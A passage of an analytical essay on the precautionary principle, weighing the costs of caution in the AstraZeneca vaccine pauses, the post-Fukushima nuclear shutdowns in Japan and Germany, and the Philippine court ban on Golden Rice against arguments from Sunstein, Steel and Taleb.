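In March 2021, a few months into Europe's covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors reported unusual blood clots in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency advised that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries resumed using it, several with age limits. On 7 April the agency reported a possible link with the clots. Britain had never paused, but that day its advisers recommended offering people under 30 a different vaccine. Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine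 a week later.

Doctors had seen cases of the clots and could soon estimate a rate, so the harm was uncertain but not speculative. In the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), statisticians at Cambridge estimated the rate and compared the clots with the intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. *Putting risks into context* (2021), in The BMJ, explains that they chose intensive care because they thought people would find it about as serious as a clot. The table gives their figures per 100,000 people when 2 in every 10,000 catch the virus each day, roughly the British rate that March.

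| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Clots caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

On this measure, the vaccine did slightly more harm than good for people in their twenties, but among people in their sixties it prevented about 70 intensive-care admissions for every clot.

The infection rate matters as much as age. At 6 infections per 10,000 a day, roughly the British rate in February, the Winton Centre put the benefit for people in their twenties at 2.2 admissions prevented, twice the number of clots. The benefit is proportional to the infection rate, so for this group it equals the number of clots at about 3 infections per 10,000 a day. This helps to explain why regulators with the same data gave different advice. The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* notes that infections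 were more common on the continent than in Britain, and the European agency recommended no age limit.

The comparison leaves out several benefits of vaccination. A patient runs the risk of a clot once but keeps the protection for longer than 16 weeks, and the statisticians did not count milder illness, long covid or infections passed to other people. But a young person who could get an equally good vaccine at once had little reason to accept any risk of a clot. If the other vaccine was weeks away, it was fair to compare the risk of a clot with the risk of catching covid during the wait.

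A pause for every age group is hard to defend on these figures. Suppose it delayed vaccination by one week for 100,000 people in their sixties who had no other vaccine available. Even at the low March rate, the delay would lead to about 0.9 extra intensive care admissions, over four times the number of clots the vaccine would ever have caused in that group. Officials did not have these figures on 11 March, when a few days' delay could still provide useful information. But they knew that covid was far more dangerous to older people, and they could have paused vaccination only for the young.

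The pauses may also have reduced public confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine. In YouGov's polls that month, many more people in Germany, France, Spain and Italy considered it unsafe than before, while most people in Britain still trusted it. The polls can't separate the effect of the pauses from that of the news about clots. Some of those who lost confidence may have accepted a different vaccine, in which case the pauses did them less harm. Hiding the clots to protect confidence would have been dishonest, and would probably have damaged confidence more once people found out.

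### How often caution is a false alarm

Thalidomide, the heart drugs and the AstraZeneca vaccine are famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often caution goes wrong. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained only cases where officials had ignored early warnings. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume (2013), two researchers looked for false alarms themselves.

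Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most from a handful of books and articles. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

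Four cases passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn for fear of a blight that proved much milder than expected. In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not appear to matter in humans. The FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation for nearly twenty years, although irradiated food is safe for consumers.

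The fourth case was the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. A new swine flu had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, and one died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000, which is close to the rate of clots from the AstraZeneca vaccine in middle age. But the swine flu epidemic never came, so the vaccine had no benefit to set against the harm. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned.

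About a third of the other 84 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the evidence was still inconclusive. Hansen and Tickner thought this was true of the long-term effects of mobile phones. The rest included scares that regulators never acted on, and choices in which avoiding one risk increased another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

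The review shows that critics of regulation often call precautions false alarms too soon. But it can't support the broader conclusion, because four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautions turn out to be needless. Measuring that rate would require a sample of all precautionary measures, including those nobody complained about. Two of the four genuine false alarms, the corn and the flu vaccine, were not restrictions on a product.

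The definition of a false alarm also keeps the count low. Hansen and Tickner left out the scare over the measles vaccine and autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents refused it and vaccination rates in Britain fell. They did not count open cases as false alarms, even when regulators had acted, and a strict ban can keep a case open by preventing anyone from gathering evidence of safety. Such a review also could not detect most of the drug lag, because a company that abandons a medicine when trials cost too much leaves no safety record to examine.

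## Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and knocked out most of the generators that powered its cooling pumps. Three reactors melted down. Japan and Germany then shut reactors that had not failed, and economists have since estimated how many deaths the shutdowns caused. A reactor accident is an uncertain harm but not a speculative one, because one had already happened at Chernobyl in 1986, but two accidents on this scale give only a rough idea of how often to expect another.

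### What the two governments did

Japan's nuclear reactors all shut down after Fukushima, though the country never passed a law to give up nuclear power. Operators stopped the reactors one by one for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none of the country's 54 reactors was running. Two at Ohi ran for about a year from July 2012, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015, when a reactor on Kyushu restarted. The burden of proof had moved to the operators, who now had to satisfy a new regulator, under stricter standards, before restarting plants they had run for decades.

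Germany closed its reactors by law. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of all 17, weakening an earlier plan to phase them out. After Fukushima it reversed that decision, closed the oldest reactors and set 2022 as the end date for the rest. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that the 2011 closures removed 12 gigawatts, about half of the country's nuclear capacity. When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run for one more winter, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

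Japan has since returned to nuclear power. It had restarted fourteen reactors by the end of 2025, and in early 2026 the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the accident. A 2023 law lets Japanese reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent offline. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Germany has not restarted any reactors, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026.

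### Cold homes in Japan

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, linked deaths in Japan to higher electricity prices after the reactors closed. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which cost more. Households then used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, uses monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. Each of the country's ten electricity regions had a single supplier, which needed the ministry's permission to raise its rates and had to justify the request by its costs. Price rises therefore came from the supply side, and they differed widely between regions. The table gives the rises for five regions.

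| Region | Nuclear share of electricity before 2011 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

The economists knew what households spent on electricity but not how much they used, so they calculated use from spending and prices. If the price rises by 10 per cent and spending by only 7 per cent, use has fallen by about 3 per cent. They found that households cut back a month or two after a price rise, and most of all in winter. They then estimated how many more people died in cold months than in mild ones, and found that the difference grew as electricity became more expensive. Hot weather had little effect on deaths, which they attributed to the widespread use of air conditioning in Japanese homes.

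The working paper puts the toll in the 21 cities at 1,280 deaths or more between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so if people died at the same rate in the rest of the country, the national figure would be about 4,600.

For the accident itself, Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Official bodies have attributed very few deaths to radiation. Japan's labour ministry attributed one plant worker's fatal lung cancer to it in 2018, and in 2021 the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to exposure. Fukushima Prefecture counts more than 2,300 deaths related to the disaster, but this includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. The evacuation, a precaution against radiation,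 therefore caused most of the accident's deaths, because moving frail people out of hospitals and nursing homes was itself dangerous.

According to the working paper's abstract, higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on extrapolating from the big cities to the whole country, because the 1,280 deaths estimated for the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from evacuation and projected radiation together. The true national figure could be higher than the extrapolated 4,600 because the countryside has an older population than the big cities, or lower because homes in the north rely more on kerosene. The published article has a new title, and its abstract no longer includes the comparison.

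The deaths caused by the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it could be expected to prevent in future accidents, not with the toll of an accident that had already happened. Japan had had one such accident in about forty years of nuclear power. If that is the rate, a four-year shutdown would prevent a tenth of an accident on average. If the shutdown caused 4,600 deaths over those four years, it would have saved lives on balance only if each accident would kill more than about 46,000 people, which is over thirty times the toll of Fukushima.

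There are reasons to doubt the estimate of 4,600 deaths. Oil was expensive in those years, and electricity prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no reactors, so the shutdown did not cause the whole increase. The government was also urging people to save electricity, which could have left homes colder whatever the price. But the estimate leaves out anyone killed by smoke from the extra coal and oil. The deaths resulted from the shutdown as Japan carried it out, and the government could have prevented some of them while keeping the reactors shut by paying part of poor households' winter bills.

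### Coal smoke in Germany

In Germany, the danger came from the fuel that replaced nuclear power. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this is the value placed on deaths from air pollution.

The three economists used data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicted each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and the limits of the transmission grid. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had stayed open. Deschenes explains that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the model accounted for the faster growth of renewables.

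Their 2019 working paper estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, and roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, gives totals of 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. By its calculation, fossil fuels would have supplied about 27 per cent of German electricity in 2023 if the reactors had stayed open, instead of the actual 47 per cent.

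Researchers cannot identify the individuals killed by pollution from the extra coal. They estimate the number of deaths from how much pollution the coal produced, how many people breathed it and how much it raised their risk of death, and an error at any step changes the total. The projection of 130 radiation deaths from Fukushima relies on similar reasoning, so a critic who rejects modelled deaths from coal should reject those too. The German totals also depend on what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima. Several of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway under the phase-out plan that Merkel's government weakened in 2010. The European Union also caps emissions from power plants, so some of the extra German carbon dioxide may have been offset by lower emissions elsewhere, but that would not help people living downwind of a German coal plant.

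Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that a policymaker would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. We can estimate roughly by how much. Their estimate of the annual cost of the closures is €375 million to €1 billion for each of the eight reactors closed in 2011. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, or one every 7,500 reactor-years. At that rate, closing a reactor is worthwhile only if an accident would cost at least €2.8 trillion to €7.5 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €180 billion.

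### What the defenders of closure counted

A German accident could have been much worse than Fukushima, where the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea. In 2011 an insurance study put the damage from a worst-case accident at about €6 trillion, though Germany's renewable energy federation, which commissioned the study, had an interest in a high number. If that figure is right and every accident is a worst-case one, the closures come close to paying for themselves. The second assumption is very pessimistic given the record so far.

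The ethics commission that Merkel appointed after Fukushima did not rely on such calculations. Some members thought nobody could put a limit on the damage from a reactor accident, so multiplying it by a small probability made no sense. This view is close to maximin. Others were willing to compare nuclear power with its alternatives but thought safer ones were available. Both groups recommended phasing out nuclear power within about a decade. The evidence on coal most weakens the second group's case, which depended on what would replace the reactors. The first group could reply that coal smoke, however deadly, has never forced a government to evacuate a region. But burning coal also warms the climate, and nobody can put a firm limit on that damage either.

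Defenders of the closures also cited radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons as reasons to close the plants. Deschenes concedes that the benefits of less waste and fewer accidents are hard to quantify. Still, Germany needed permanent storage for decades of existing waste whether or not it closed the plants early, though running them longer would have added to that waste. Proliferation is a good reason to control the trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology, but a weaker reason to close working reactors in a country that has renounced nuclear weapons.

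### The paralysis objection

Nine years before Fukushima, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used nuclear power as an example in an attack on the precautionary principle. He takes the strong version of the principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To avoid a caricature, he adds that the risk must be scientifically plausible, but he sets that threshold very low. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that this version offers no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

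The risk of a meltdown meets the principle's threshold, so the principle requires Germany to close the reactor. The risk from burning more coal meets it too, so the principle also forbids replacing the reactor with coal. Going without the electricity is also risky, as the Japanese winters suggest. The argument holds whether or not coal is more dangerous than uranium. Ten deaths a year from the extra coal would be enough, because the strong principle applies to any risk, regardless of how its size compares with that of another. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

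A choice that reduces one risk but raises another is called a risk-risk trade-off. Germany's choice created what Sunstein calls a substitute risk. A rule can also deprive people of something that would have helped them, as with the drug lag, or make them poorer and therefore less healthy. Sunstein reports estimates that one life is lost for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs, but notes that researchers dispute the link.

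His example is a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and save between six and just over a hundred lives. Spending that much might cause as many as 30 deaths, so on the least favourable figures the rule would kill more people than it saved. The Japanese study is better evidence that higher costs can cause deaths, because it traces the effects of a specific price rise during specific cold months.

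### Why the principle seems to give advice

Even if the strong principle forbids everything, many people find its advice clear. Sunstein thinks this is because they notice only some of the risks, and he uses psychology to explain which ones.

People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. This fits Germany well because Germans saw the explosions at Fukushima on television and many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas a death from coal smoke looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out.

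Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. It leads people to fear what a new technology might do to them and to overlook what they would miss without it. This explains opposition to a new medicine better than it explains the German closures, because the reactors were already running and closing them meant giving up cheap electricity that people already had. If Luddism means attachment to the existing order, it also describes the Germans poorly, because they were dismantling part of that order and rapidly building wind and solar power.

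Sunstein also blames a belief that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. The earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing, yet people abroad mostly associate the word "Fukushima" with reactors. But this belief can't explain why people tolerated coal plants, which aren't natural either. Sunstein's remark that unfamiliar risks cause more alarm than familiar ones explains this better, since Germans had lived with coal smoke for generations.

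None of this proves that the opponents of nuclear power were wrong. The German anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s and objected to nuclear waste and the risk of accidents long before Fukushima. Vivid memories can lead people to exaggerate a danger, or to take seriously one they had forgotten too readily.

### Replies to Sunstein

Defenders of precaution often object that Sunstein attacks only the strong version of the principle. He agrees, and calls the weak versions "unobjectionable and important". The Rio wording can't paralyse anyone, because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. For the same reason, it could not have settled whether Merkel should close the reactors. Her critics objected to the cost of closing them and did not argue that the risk of a meltdown was unproven.

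Steel defends a more demanding principle than Rio's, but he agrees with Sunstein that several popular replies fail. Ignoring risks for which the evidence falls below a fixed threshold does not help here, since the evidence that coal smoke kills is at least as good as the evidence about meltdowns. Another reply is to judge a precaution only by the danger that prompted it, which would mean leaving coal out of a decision about nuclear power. Sunstein objects to this same narrowness, and Steel sees no justification for disregarding a plausible and serious side effect. A third reply, that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it, fails because a government that closes a plant is also acting and is responsible for the harm that follows.

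Steel's answer is his proportionality requirement. Its first part, consistency, rules out any precaution that is forbidden by the same rule used to justify it. Suppose Germany's rule is to stop any activity that scientific evidence suggests could kill a thousand people. Under that rule, Germany must close its reactors. But if the coal power that replaces them kills 1,100 people a year, as the 2019 working paper estimated, the rule forbids that too, so it cannot justify the closures.

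A narrower rule would pass Steel's test, which rejects a rule that also forbids the precaution it is used to justify. Germany could ban any activity that might make a whole region uninhabitable within days. That would cover reactors but not coal plants, because climate change is slower. But it is hard to see why the speed of a disaster should matter so much, unless someone wrote the rule in order to close reactors. Passing the test does not by itself show that a rule is worth adopting.

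The second part, efficiency, then favours the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first. At Fukushima, water came over a sea wall that was too low and flooded backup generators in basements. Operators elsewhere could raise walls, move generators uphill and fit filters to catch radioactive material before it escapes. If such measures made the reactors safe enough, efficiency would favour them over closure, which costs €3 billion a year or more. Steel's principle therefore gives an answer here, whereas Sunstein argues that the strong version gives none. Whether Steel's answer is right depends on how much risk would remain after the improvements, which neither study of the closures estimates.

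Some defenders of the precautionary principle would say that Germany misapplied it. Under the European Commission's guidance, for example, officials would have had to count the deaths from coal as a harm of closing the plants. Sunstein supports weighing all the risks, with careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. But he regards this as a substantial change to the principle rather than a correct use of it, so his disagreement with these defenders is partly about the name.

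The practical advice is the same whether or not closing the reactors is called Luddism. Coal smoke killed people every year, while a German meltdown might never have happened. A government that wanted to end both coal and nuclear power could have closed its coal plants first. Germany closed its reactors first, and its 2020 coal law allows the last coal plants to run until 2038.

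## Golden Rice and the burden of proof

Unlike opponents of nuclear power, who could point to Chernobyl and Fukushima, opponents of Golden Rice have no accident to cite, so the harm they fear is strictly speculative. Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A and which ordinary rice grains lack. Children who live mostly on rice may get too little vitamin A, which can blind them and make them more likely to die of measles or diarrhoea.

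TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* repeats the usual World Health Organization estimate that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within twelve months. That estimate is decades old and probably too high now, because many countries have since handed out vitamin capsules and vaccinated against measles. The present harm is still large, though. *Trends and mortality effects of vitamin A deficiency in children* (Stevens et al., 2015) attributed about 106,000 deaths in 2013 to the deficiency, more than 95 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

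### From the laboratory to the courts

A team led by Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg published the first version of Golden Rice in 2000. It contained about 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram of rice. In 2005 researchers at the company Syngenta replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize and reported up to 37 micrograms. The inventors donated the technology to poor farmers, according to *Malusog Rice* by the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice). PhilRice, a state body, developed the crop with the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) and named it Malusog, or "healthy".

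PhilRice applied for a field trial of Golden Rice in February 2017. It reports that food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States gave the rice favourable safety assessments in 2018. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. The pro-biotechnology Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023) describes a first harvest of just over 100 tons from 17 sites in late 2022. PhilRice wanted the crop to reach a tenth of national rice production and to feed every household at risk of vitamin A deficiency.

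Some farmers rejected Golden Rice. In August 2013 protesters in Camarines Sur uprooted a field of trial plants, an act about as close to the Luddites' frame-breaking as any in the modern dispute over precaution. Ten years later a spokesperson for a local group said they would do it again if necessary, according to Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023). In October 2022 MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, joined Greenpeace and others in asking for a writ of kalikasan, a court order that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

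In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit for Golden Rice, stopped work on an insect-resistant eggplant, and froze all new applications for engineered organisms until the government showed how it would monitor them. In August the court changed the ruling but kept the ban on the two crops, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their impact, the Inquirer reports. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still pending and the ban still in force in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), and there has been no clear report of a reversal since.

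The same regulators approved another engineered rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in April 2026, and MASIPAG wants it suspended too. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) mentions the approval in its account of a biotechnology workshop for Philippine judges, including some from the Supreme Court. ISAAA, which promotes engineered crops, ran the workshop with the industry group CropLife.

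### What the delay may have cost

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) tried to put a price on India's delay in introducing Golden Rice. They estimated the value of the health benefits the crop would have brought, then asked how much harm the government must have expected from it for the delay to make sense.

A government may delay approving a crop even when it expects the benefit to slightly exceed the harm, if approval is hard to undo and better information is on the way. Suppose the crop is worth 100, and the damage will be either 0 or 180 with equal probability. Approving now is worth 10 on average. If waiting a year costs 10 in lost benefits but reveals whether the crop is harmful, the government can then approve the harmless crop, for a gain of 90, or refuse the harmful one, for a gain of 0. Waiting is therefore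 worth 45 on average. Economists call this gain the value of waiting, and Wesseler and Zilberman include it in their model so that they do not mistake ordinary prudence for extreme fear.

"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" concluded that the Indian government must have acted as if Golden Rice would do at least $199 million of harm a year for about a decade. It estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years to the delay over the same decade, equivalent to the deaths of 20,000 small children who would each have lived another 70 years. Added up over the decade, $199 million a year comes to only about $1,400 per life-year lost. Anyone who puts a higher value on a year of life must conclude that the feared harm was larger still, or that the delay was even less reasonable.

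The calculation assumes that India had a usable crop and chose not to approve it. If the crop was not ready, we can't infer from the delay what the government feared.

### Whether precaution caused the delay

Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that Golden Rice was not ready. Breeders had to cross the new trait into varieties that farmers already liked, and the resulting plants yielded less than the originals. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) acknowledged the problem in 2014, after trials in several places, and went back to work with a different version. The protesters had destroyed one field, but the breeders had others, and low yields would have deterred farmers regardless of what Greenpeace said.

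Indian breeders had similar trouble. Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues (2017) crossed an earlier version into Swarna, one of India's most popular rice varieties, and got stunted, pale plants with little grain. The inserted DNA had landed in the middle of a gene the plant needs for normal growth. The decade Wesseler and Zilberman studied ended before anyone had fixed this, so the 1.4 million life-years are a poor measure of the harm precaution did in India.

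Potrykus blames regulation for much of the delay anyway. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, he argued that the rules for engineered crops had delayed Golden Rice by years without making anyone safer. Regulators assess each insertion of DNA separately, and a full set of safety studies is expensive, so developers pick one insertion early and stay with it. When that one turns out badly, as it did here, they lose years that a conventional breeder would not. His point is fair, but it makes regulation one cause among several, and nobody has shown how much sooner a good variety would have appeared under lighter rules.

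Philippine regulators took almost four and a half years after the first application for this version to approve it for planting, and by October 2026 the ban had lasted another two and a half. Precaution can therefore directly account for at most about seven of the 26 years since 2000, and some of those seven were spent on tests that any new food plant would need.

Stone and Glover's argument largely refutes the charge that precaution killed children on a vast scale before 2014. It does not excuse the ban, which stopped a crop that farmers were already growing. But the ban's toll is probably modest, because most deaths from vitamin A deficiency occur outside South-East Asia, and the Philippines has other ways to fight it. According to the country's national nutrition surveys, the share of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, with no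 Golden Rice on sale. It rose again to about 20 per cent by 2013, so capsules and fortified food have not eliminated the deficiency.

The benefit is also an estimate. Feeding studies show that the body can turn the beta-carotene in Golden Rice into vitamin A, but nobody has shown in a trial that eating it reduces vitamin A deficiency in a community. Families would also have to buy yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which willingness to eat it depended mostly on reliable information and on whether people expected to find it in shops.

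### The ruin argument

Some opponents of engineered crops think no number of saved children could justify growing them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that such crops carry a risk of ruin, meaning total and irreversible failure. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, takes the idea from gambling. A player who loses everything can't win it back, so he should refuse a bet that might ruin him even if it pays well on average.

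Taleb and his co-authors argue that when an action might severely damage health or the environment worldwide, its promoters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other actions, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This limit answers much of Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything. The rule would not automatically ban a nuclear plant, because a reactor accident is terrible but local. It also would not forbid a coal plant built in its place merely because smoke kills people nearby. Taleb and his co-authors argue that engineered crops are different because seeds and genes spread by themselves and nobody can recall them.

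The argument does not ignore probabilities, as maximin does. It depends on what happens to a small probability when people take the risk again and again. If each new crop has a chance *p* of causing ruin, the chance of getting through one crop safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore:

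1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Philippines has approved 225 engineered traits for food, feed, processing or planting, according to Manila Bulletin, so the table starts there.

| Chance of ruin per crop | After 225 crops | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The mathematics is correct, and it is a good reason not to judge such risks one at a time. But ruin becomes near certain only if *p* stays above some fixed level. If people learn from each crop and the risk halves every time, starting at 1 in 1,000, the total never exceeds 1 in 500. The formula also assumes that each crop's risk is independent of the others. If the risk depends instead on whether genetic engineering is dangerous in general, the early crops have already partly tested that, and later ones add less risk than the table suggests.

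A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without an accident, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of an accident per trial is below 3 divided by *n*. For 225 crops, that limit is 1.3 per cent. A clean record is therefore compatible with the first row of the table. Taleb is right that it can't rule out a rare catastrophe, so it is also necessary to ask how a crop could cause one.

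To cause a catastrophe, Golden Rice would have to spread, do enormous harm wherever it went, and resist every attempt to remove it. There is some evidence that engineered crops can spread. Witnesses at the Philippine Court of Appeals said that "sige-sige" corn, a cross between engineered corn and a traditional white variety that is a staple in Mindanao, had spread among farmers without a permit. One witness said that regulators had done nothing when told about it. But nobody showed that the corn had made anyone ill. Rice also mostly pollinates itself, and a yellow grain gives a weed no obvious advantage in the wild.

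The nearest precedent for a crop failing everywhere at once is the American corn blight of 1970. Seed companies had bred the same trait into most of the country's corn to make hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a fungus, and farmers lost about 15 per cent of the harvest. This supports Taleb's worry about planting the same thing over a huge area. But the trait came from conventional breeding, which his rule would have allowed, and farmers recovered by switching to other seed.

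Taleb and his co-authors think conventional breeding is safer because farmers select plants gradually and locally, which keeps mistakes small. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine disagreed in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Its committee examined more than 900 studies and compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten engineered crops for twenty years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten few. The committee found no sound evidence that the engineered crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It recommended regulating plants by their new traits and possible hazards, since conventional methods can also produce large changes. It also acknowledged that long-term environmental effects were hard to establish.

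Later evidence has mostly been consistent with this. At the workshop for judges, which an industry group had helped to organize, a former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines said that data from 2016 to 2025 had shown no harm to health. Pests have meanwhile become harder to control. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues (2023) counted 11 species, in seven countries, that had evolved resistance to crops engineered to kill them. Farmers lose a useful tool as a result, but that loss does not amount to ruin.

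So the case for ruin rests on a probability nobody can estimate and a mechanism nobody has described in any detail. Its premises look weak for rice, which a farmer has to plant every season. The case deserves more weight for an organism designed to spread, such as a mosquito engineered to pass a gene to nearly all its offspring.

### Proof that nobody can supply

The Philippine Court of Appeals banned Golden Rice until government agencies "submit proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive and who has to pay for research. The agronomist Ted Mendoza told the judges that when farmers reported allergies near fields of engineered corn, officials asked them to prove that the corn was responsible. A poor farmer can't run a toxicology study, so there is good reason to ask the developer for evidence first.

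No developer can prove that a food is harmless, however. If 3,000 people eat Golden Rice for a year and none falls ill, the rule of thumb used above shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would be harmed in a year. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million people, and the trial would still miss harms that take more than a year to appear. An opponent can always name a rarer or slower harm. The judges' original freeze made safety even harder to demonstrate, because it blocked new applications even for contained experiments and field trials, which would supply the evidence.

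In 2015 the Supreme Court had stopped field tests of the engineered eggplant on precautionary grounds, but the next year it withdrew that decision because the tests were already over. The justices added that a ruling on the merits might delay further research, and that the future threat was "more imagined than real".

The appeal judges also stretched the precautionary principle by treating a lack of full scientific certainty as a sufficient reason for a ban. The Rio Declaration only rules it out as an excuse for delay. Daily Tribune's *SC halts quarrying in Bulacan forest reserve, issues writ of kalikasan* (2026) reports a very different use of precaution. In that case the Supreme Court stopped a company from digging in a protected watershed, and the company had a burden to meet because technical findings had shown that its work had already increased erosion and destroyed crops.

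The judges had better grounds for their complaints about monitoring. They found that the Bureau of Plant Industry, which issues the permits, read the scientific literature and waited for complaints instead of checking whether people who ate the new crops stayed well. One expert replied that it makes no sense to monitor for a danger that the risk assessment did not find. Skipping such monitoring saves money, but it relies on the assessors having thought of everything, and an opponent answered, "If you don't look you won't find." For a new staple food, some inexpensive checking seems reasonable. The court could have ordered it and let the planting continue.

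The judges also ruled on procedural grounds. The committee that assessed the field trial in Isabela province had no local elected official on it until July 2019, two months after the permit was issued. The judges held that this invalidated the trial permit, and with it the permit to grow the rice commercially. They rejected "substantial compliance" because the stakes were so high. Local people should have a say, but adding an official to a committee doesn't show whether the rice is safe.

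One witness, an organic farmer named Mael Jethel Kapunan, feared that he would lose his organic certificate because of stray engineered seed. He admitted under cross-examination that he would not have opposed Golden Rice without that threat. Like the Luddites, he was worried about his livelihood, and the government could address that worry with insurance or compensation. But when the judges asked whether such measures would change his mind, he said no, because he also feared for farmers' health. If no safeguard or test result could ever satisfy him about health, the usual charge of Luddism begins to fit.

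### A standard that a developer can meet

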